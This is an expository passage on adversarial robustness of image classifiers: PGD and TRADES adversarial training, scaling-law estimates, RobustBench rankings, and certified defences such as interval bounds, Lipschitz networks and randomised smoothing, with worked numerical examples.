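Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of two defences, both of which trained the network on attacked images, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with FGSM in 2014. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents the version that held up, which uses a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

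### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done their worst to every picture:

minimise over θ  the average over (x, y) of  [ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker tries to reach the maximum inside the brackets, and the trainer tries to make that maximum as small as possible on average. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work of 1939. FGSM training solves the inner problem in one step, as if the loss were linear. If the inner maximum were small enough for every picture, no permitted perturbation could fool the network, but nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network.

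PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation within the budget. It starts from a random point within the budget and takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient. After each step, it projects the image back to the nearest permitted one, which in the ℓ∞ norm only means clipping each value separately. Suppose the budget confines a red value to between 112 and 128 and the step size is 2. If the value starts at 125 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, which the projection clips to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step brings the value down to 126. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it cannot make this kind of correction.

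The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could have settled on low ones. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The perturbations it found were as far apart as random points within the budget, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. The experiment does not rule out a rare, much higher maximum that all 100,000 runs missed.

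### Why the attacked picture can train the network

The trainer also needs the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, allows the trainer to find the worst perturbation, treat the attacked picture as fixed, and compute the weight gradient there as usual, even though changing the weights also changes the attacker's best perturbation.

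The four-pixel classifier shows why. Its first pixel has a value of 56 and a weight of 1.5 in dog's lead over ship. An attacker with a budget of 8 darkens the pixel to 48, so it contributes 1.5 × 48 = 72 points. If the trainer raises the weight to 1.51, the attacker still does best by darkening the pixel to 48, and the contribution rises to 72.48. The slope of the contribution with respect to the weight is therefore 48, the same as if the trainer had treated 48 as an ordinary pixel value.

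The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that its maximum is found exactly, and neither is true for a deep network trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

### One training step and its cost

For CIFAR-10, a single step of their procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and add random noise of up to 8 grey levels to every value.
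2. Run seven PGD steps of 2 grey levels each against the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights and throw the attacked pictures away.

The next time a picture comes up, the attack starts from a new random point and faces a different network.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to count the compute used in training. The unit is one forward pass, which runs the network once on a picture. Computing the weight gradient takes about two more units, so an ordinary training step takes three. A PGD step takes about two, one for the forward pass and one for the gradient with respect to the picture alone. By this count the seven-step procedure takes 7 × 2 + 3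 = 17 units, nearly six times as much as ordinary training.

Other papers reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and *Fast is better than free* (2020) returns to a single FGSM step but starts from a random point. RobustBench lists networks trained with these methods at 41.47 and 43.21 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 44.04 per cent of a network trained with full PGD.

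### Capacity and the first results

A network that resists attack has to give the same answer throughout a small box around each picture, so it needs a more complicated boundary between the classes than a network that only has to classify the pictures themselves correctly. Mądry and colleagues tested this by repeatedly doubling the size of a small MNIST network. The smallest versions could learn to classify ordinary digits, but under PGD training they assigned every digit to the same class. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with layers ten times as wide also did better than the standard version.

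Networks trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD, even when their capacity was increased. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the networks learned to recognise them.

Their main MNIST network trained against 40 PGD steps with a budget of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network used the wide design and a budget of 8/255. These are the percentages of test pictures each classified correctly:

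| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7 | 64.2 |

With ordinary training, a network of the same MNIST design correctly classified 99.2 per cent of unaltered digits but only 6.4 per cent under FGSM. Restarting the 40-step attack 20 times lowered the adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy from 93.2 to 90.4 per cent, so the starting point mattered somewhat, even though the final losses were similar. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". That result has also proved sound, since AutoAttack later lowered the measured accuracy by less than two points.

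### Other budgets and other norms

Adversarial training protects a network against the perturbations used in training, but the protection may not extend far beyond them. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they raised the attacker's budget just above that limit. The training objective does not reward the network for resisting larger changes.

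Protection can also fail to carry over between norms, as two linear classifiers of CIFAR-10-sized pictures illustrate. In each, the absolute sizes of the weights add up to 1. One classifier spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 values, and the other puts it all on a single value. Leaving aside the limits on brightness, the largest shifts an attacker can cause in the score are:

| Attacker's budget | Evenly spread weights | All weight on one value |
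|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 in ℓ2 | 0.009 | 0.5 |

Suppose both classifiers give the right class a lead of 0.04. They are equally safe from the ℓ∞ attacker, but the ℓ2 attacker easily defeats the one that relies on a single value. With a lead of 0.02, the classifier that relies evenly on many values resists the ℓ2 attacker but not the ℓ∞ attacker. Training against one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness to the other, and RobustBench measures the two separately.

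Some protection may still carry over to types of change not used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network only against ℓ∞ changes, but it kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 changes of up to 4.5, which are large enough to confuse a person. That test used only PGD, so a different attack might have found more errors.

### TRADES

PGD training uses only attacked pictures, so its loss does not separate two kinds of failure. A network can get a picture wrong before any attack, or it can get the picture right but change its answer when an attacker alters it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each failure its own term:

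loss(θ, x, y)  +  β · max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The first term rewards the right answer on the unaltered image, and the second, weighted by β, penalises any change in the probabilities under attack. This method is called TRADES.

Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on the original picture and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23, so with β = 5 the total loss is about 1.24. Most of the loss comes from the change in probabilities, even though the network still classifies the attacked picture correctly. A network that gave every picture the same probabilities would have zero divergence, but its first term would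 be high.

With the same network design, TRADES raised robust accuracy from 44.04 to 53.08 per cent in the RobustBench ranking and lowered clean accuracy from 87.14 to 84.92 per cent. The TRADES network was trained with a budget of 0.031, very slightly below 8/255. TRADES also requires more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues count 21 forward passes for a ten-step attack, including one to record the network's output on the original picture. Comparing that output with the one for the attacked picture and computing the weight gradient takes another six. The total of 27 is nine times the computation of an ordinary training step.

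### Robust overfitting and the need for more pictures

In ordinary training, a network can usually run through the same pictures many times without losing much accuracy on new ones. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures peaks partway through and then declines, even though robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising. This decline is called robust overfitting, and the simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network as it was at the peak.

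Early stopping brought PGD training to 53.42 per cent accuracy on attacked images, slightly ahead of TRADES, though the PGD-trained network had layers twice as wide. Part of the apparent advantage of newer training methods may therefore have come from when their designers stopped training.

Robust overfitting suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures were too few. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from, and used an ordinary classifier to label them. Some of the labels were bound to be wrong, but the divergence term in TRADES doesn't use labels, so mislabelled pictures can still train the network to keep its output stable. Robust accuracy reached 59.53 per cent, and clean accuracy rose to 89.69 per cent.

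Gowal and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of data more clearly in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Adding extra real images to CIFAR-10 raised a large network's accuracy under attack from 57.14 to 65.87 per cent and its clean accuracy from 85.29 to 91.10 per cent. The network was a WideResNet-70-16. More data thus improved both measures, which rebalancing the two terms of TRADES would not be expected to do.

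Researchers next turned to generated pictures. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10's own training set can produce as many new examples as the trainer wants. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) report that WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20 per cent accuracy under attack when trained with a million generated pictures, and 66.56 per cent with extra real ones. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) gives 60.07 per cent for the same training method without either. The generated pictures therefore brought well over half the benefit of the real ones, although the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10. They probably help by giving the network too many different examples to memorise.

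Better image generators raised accuracy further. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues used 100 million generated pictures to reach 66.10 per cent. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69 per cent with the same network design and half as many pictures. Their pictures came from a newer diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture step by step.

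The table lists the highest results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 over time, with the two earliest methods for comparison. Each robust accuracy is the lowest that RobustBench lists for that model under any attack.

| Year | Work | Added pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
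| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Progress was slower without added pictures of any kind. Huang traces it from 44.04 per cent to 53.08 with TRADES, 53.42 with early stopping, 57.20 with the larger network of Gowal and colleagues, and 60.07 with better augmentation (altering the training pictures by cropping or combining them). A redesigned network then reached 61.10 per cent with 147 million weights, compared with 267 million for WideResNet-70-16.

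### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90 per cent

If more pictures and larger networks keep helping, enough of both might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources spent on training. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from seven generators of different quality. The main formula is

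L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of pictures. The other letters stand for constants that they estimated from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects E, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Worse generated pictures raise E and also change B.

The formula accurately predicted results for two generators left out of the fit. It also implied that, with good pictures, a trainer with more computation available should increase the size of the network and the number of pictures at about the same rate. By this standard, the leading network of 2023 was too large for the number of pictures used to train it. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59 per cent, compared with 70.69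 for the 2023 network. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation to train the network that reached 73.71 per cent.

The long-range prediction was that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. The record-setting network took just over 10²¹ operations.

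The estimate of 10³⁰ operations extrapolates far beyond the data. By Bartoldson and colleagues' own formula for compute, the largest run used in the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, more than nine orders of magnitude fewer. The estimate also assumes WideResNets and the training methods of 2023. A more efficient method would change the fitted curve, and the researchers conclude that progress depends on finding one.

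The researchers then asked whether the ceiling came from the networks or from the test. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three of the researchers labelled the attacked versions of these pictures, and on average got about 64 per cent right. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 labelled the same pictures, and on the same assumption its accuracy would be 85.31 per cent.

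Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. So a change of 8/255 can alter what a picture this small appears to show, contrary to the assumption behind the budget. Excluding the 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent.

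The close match between the two figures near 90 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The study had only three human participants, all involved in the research, and they also mislabelled some of the unattacked pictures. The attack targeted the network, not people, so the 90.46 per cent figure does not measure human robust accuracy. The invalid pictures are stronger evidence because anyone can inspect them, and they make 100 per cent an unreasonable goal on this test.

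### The ranking in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, a comparison published in July, Bunzel (2026) ranks MeanSparse as the most robust network on CIFAR-10, with 93.6 per cent clean and 75.28 per cent robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks it second, behind the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The rankings differ because Bunzel uses the AutoAttack score, whereas RobustBench uses the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

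MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024, is an addition to a network that has already had adversarial training. It flattens small variations of the network's internal values around their average. This removes some of the small changes an attacker could exploit, but a flattened stretch also has no slope, so it hides the gradient. The attack that lowered the score used BPDA to get around this. RobustBench reports the same reversal for two CIFAR-10 networks, and RobustBench does so for one on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

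| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues (2023), CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared and the network ended up below its original score. The record at 8/255 is therefore 73.71 per cent, set in 2024. In July 2026 Bunzel noted that the ranking still contained no newer model than that year's.

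In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), Kai Wang replaced the final layer of existing robust networks with one that measures how far a picture's internal features are from a typical example of each class. The new layer computes these typical examples partly from the original network's predictions on the current batch of pictures. In the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it raised robust accuracy from 74.1 to 76.4 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7 to 91.9 per cent.

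These figures come from an evaluation designed for this defence and are not comparable with the ranking. The new layer depends on which class the original network ranks first, so its output can change abruptly, and Kai Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates gradients. The evaluation therefore attacks the original network and a smoothed copy of the defence, tests the resulting images on the defence itself, and also uses Square Attack. An early version seemed robust until images made by attacking the original network defeated it. The 2.3-point gain is about as large as the one MeanSparse lost, so outside attackers need to test the defence before the result can count as a record.

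### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which hides how much accuracy they all lose on unattacked images (clean accuracy). Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models in the ranking with that of ordinary classifiers. The last two columns give the average difference in percentage points, first from the best ordinary classifier on record and then from an ordinary network of the same design, if a score for that network had been published.

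| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best | Gap to the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

(Some captions in the paper contradict its tables. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64 per cent clean accuracy, which most of them do.)

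Comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design gives the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers often use newer designs and far more training data. However, this comparison covers only 41 of the 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 test and 10 of the 38 on CIFAR-100. The ordinary networks' scores come from published papers with varying training methods. Some of the robust networks also had extra data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which would make the true loss of accuracy larger than the table shows.

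The averages also include old and weak models. The ten models with the highest AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 average 93.65 per cent clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100 the gap is still 21.21 points, so despite the recent gains on CIFAR-10, robust networks remain far less accurate than ordinary ones on a harder task. Whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable depends on why adversarial examples exist.

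Some designers combine a robust network with an ordinary one to lose less accuracy on clean images. MixedNUTS, one such method from 2024, has 95.19 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the RobustBench ranking, 1.5 points more than the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Its robust accuracy is 69.71 per cent, four points less than theirs.

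## Defences with a mathematical guarantee, 2018 to 2026

The record of 73.71 per cent is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could find more errors. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the classifier's answer to a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and with such a proof. A picture without a proof may still be safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

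The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy depends on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both for small seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A network trained for certification scored 36.69 per cent under AutoAttack and 35.84 per cent certified, so less than one picture in a hundred was neither misclassified under attack nor proved safe. An adversarially trained network of the same design may well be more robust, since it scored 41.99 per cent under AutoAttack. But the verification program failed to prove any of the first ten pictures safe within 1,000 seconds each, so the network's certified accuracy is close to zero.

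### Bounds for a network with two neurons

The simplest way to obtain a proof is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single picture. Take a picture with two pixels, both 0.5, and a network with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

lead = h₁ − h₂ − 0.75

The lead is the right class's logit minus the other class's. For the unaltered picture it is 1 − 0 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the network classifies the picture correctly. With a budget of 0.1, each pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ is at most 0.2. The lead is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the network classifies every picture within the budget correctly.

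In fact, no attacker can push the lead down to −0.15. That would require x₁ to be 0.4, to make h₁ small, and also 0.6, to make h₂ large. The intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same pixel. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper.

A convex relaxation keeps some of that information by enclosing each neuron's output between straight lines. Over the permitted range, h₂ never exceeds 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Putting this line in place of h₂ gives

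lead ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85,

which is lowest when both pixels are 0.4, at −0.05. The bound is tighter but still negative, because the line runs above the true value of h₂ at that point.

A complete verifier removes the remaining error by treating the two halves of the bent function separately. If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₂ is zero and the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75. If x₁ is larger, the lead simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.75. Both expressions have a minimum of 0.05, so the right class always scores highest and the picture is certified.

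Only neurons whose input can be either positive or negative within the perturbation budget need to be split into two cases, but each split can double the total number of cases. Thirty such neurons can produce more than a billion. Practical verifiers use relaxations to settle many cases at once, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of these neurons. In 2019 no complete method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons, and verifying networks of that size was feasible only if they had been trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

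Verification still takes a long time even for much smaller networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, spent 1,311 hours verifying the seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks from one training method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours without changing the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Most of the extra time evidently went on pictures for which the verifier never reached a result.

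### Training for the proof

Designers can make proofs easier by including the bounds in training. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst picture that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound computed from the network's guaranteed bounds. Training with loose interval bounds has produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise.

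Training on the bounds alone costs a great deal of clean accuracy, so most leading methods minimise a mixture:

α × loss from the interval bounds + (1 − α) × loss on an attacked picture.

Melis and colleagues changed the second term in their method, AD-CERT. The network learns to give an attacked picture the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the original. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 includes these results, in per cent:

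| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

The newer method certifies nine points more than interval bounds alone at a budget of 2/255, but only about half a point more at the usual budget of 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues likewise found that progress at larger budgets has stalled, and that older methods are competitive with newer ones when both are properly tuned.

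They also tested the common practice in this research of choosing a network's training settings by its results on the test pictures. Every method did worse when they chose the settings on separate pictures instead. The proofs for the test pictures remain valid, but the published percentages overstate the share of new pictures a network would certify.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

SortNet does best at 8/255 because its design limits how much a change in the picture can alter the output. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant, K. If the right class leads by 3 points and K is 2, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change the answer. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this kind the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

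A designer can bound K for a whole network by multiplying the constants of its layers, but the product is often far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if no real picture reaches the maximum in every layer. The certified radius, which is the size of perturbation the proof covers, shrinks as the bound grows. Many designs avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its ℓ2 length and so have a constant of exactly 1.

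Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, which limited these networks to modest sizes. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a faster way to update the matrices and trained networks with up to two billion weights. On ImageNet, their largest network certified 41.2 per cent of pictures against ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255 (about 0.14). A version trained for an ℓ2 radius of 1 certified 22.4 per cent, but its clean accuracy was only 41.0 per cent. An earlier Lipschitz network had certified 14.2 per cent. The certificates require no search or random sampling.

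### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a guarantee without examining the network's weights or restricting its design. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the defence adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common answer. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

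g(x) = arg max_c P( f(x + noise) = c ),

where the noise in each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Others had proposed smoothing before and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen and colleagues proved the largest possible one.

Suppose that f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B when noise is added to x. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

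R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly more cautious formula uses the top class alone:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.64, and 0.999 gives 1.55.

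The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noise. Adding a perturbation δ to the picture shifts the whole cloud by δ, and if the shift is small compared with σ, most of the cloud stays where it was. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most from this shift while still giving the top class with probability p_A at the original picture. It is a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the top-class probability after the shift is

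Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

In the example, the worst-case probability falls from 99 per cent to 91 per cent for a perturbation of length 0.5, to 63 per cent for length 1, and to 50 per cent for length 1.16, where the prediction could change to another class. For every other classifier with the same p_A, the probability is at least as high. Because the worst case can occur, no one can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

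### Sampling and the chance of a false certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the defence estimates it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit for p_A that has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high.
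4. If the limit is above one half, output the label and the radius that follows from it. Otherwise, abstain.

If about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is roughly 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16 from the example. Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of stating a radius that is too large. A user can lower this probability by accepting a smaller radius or drawing more samples. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1 per cent risk unacceptable where security is critical, and their own certificates have no such risk.

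The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p_A is 0.001 raised to the power of 1/100,000, or 0.99993, which corresponds to a radius of 3.81σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to 4.35σ.

Smoothing was the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 500 of them, using a ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures:

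| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Smoothing needs a classifier that still recognises pictures under heavy noise, and ordinary classifiers do not. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, smoothed a standard ResNet-50 and certified only 4 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. To fix this, they placed a denoising network in front of the classifier and smoothed the two together, leaving the classifier unchanged.

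Earlier defences had also cleaned pictures before classifying them, and attackers had broken many of them. Those defences tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, which can take any form. This denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the defence itself added, and the smoothing theorem covers the combined system however well or badly the denoiser works. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the certificates but cannot invalidate them. (Researchers later used denoised smoothing as a baseline for recovering perturbations.)

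The denoiser worked better when Salman and colleagues trained it to preserve the classifier's original answer as well as the original pixels. When they could not inspect the classifier, they trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose from 4 per cent to 33 per cent with full access to the classifier and to 31 per cent without it. A network trained on noisy pictures using Cohen and colleagues' method still did much better, reaching 52 per cent in the same comparison. Salman and colleagues also applied their method to four commercial image-labelling services.

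Two years later, better denoisers reversed that ranking. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model, which has already learned to remove noise of many strengths. At step t of its schedule, the model expects a picture of the form

√α_t × x + √(1 − α_t) × standard normal noise,

where α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The defence finds the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ², multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t, and asks the model for its estimate of the clean picture. An unmodified classifier then labels the result.

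With the best of three noise levels for each radius, the method certified 71.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3 per cent at 1.0. The best earlier results were 57.0 and 44.6 per cent. With a classifier trained further on denoised pictures, it certified 79.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at 0.25 and 65.5 per cent at 0.5. Only part of the gain came from using large classifiers trained on extra data. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8 per cent at 0.5, compared with 60.4 per cent for the best earlier method without extra data.

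The model makes its estimate in a single step, although it normally generates pictures in many. Standard multi-step denoising, which adds fresh noise at each step, produced sharper pictures, but with invented details that caused the classifier to make mistakes. A multi-step method without fresh noise gave higher accuracy on denoised pictures than the single step, but required 35 runs of the model per copy instead of one.

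Diffusion models also lose their advantage when the noise is heavy. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, the method certified 13.1 per cent of images, compared with 23.4 per cent for an earlier ensemble. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model fills in very noisy pictures with features of the wrong class.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced a related weakness to the denoising model's errors. The denoised picture equals the original plus σ times the model's error in estimating the noise, so the classifier receives pictures that differ from its training data, and the difference grows with σ. They searched for noise that made this mismatch most harmful, trained the classifier on the resulting pictures, and reported new best ℓ2 certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

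### Costs and gaps in the guarantee

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and one CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds. Adding a diffusion model makes certification slower. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues, which uses one, processed 825 noisy copies per second on a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 100,000 copies for one picture take about two minutes, and the full test set would take two weeks. Recent work often uses fewer copies. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 per CIFAR-10 picture, which lowers the largest radius that can be certified from 3.81σ to 3.20σ.

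Other researchers look for certificates that take less computation. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion systems on ImageNet, though those systems still certify more pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes tests on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

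Classifying a picture without certifying the result is much quicker. With 100 noisy copies of each picture, the ImageNet system of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per picture, but it abstained on 12 per cent of them because no label was clearly ahead. The abstention rate fell to 4 per cent with 1,000 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can often make the system abstain by moving a picture almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the top two classes are nearly tied. This does not violate the guarantee, but it may still suit the attacker.

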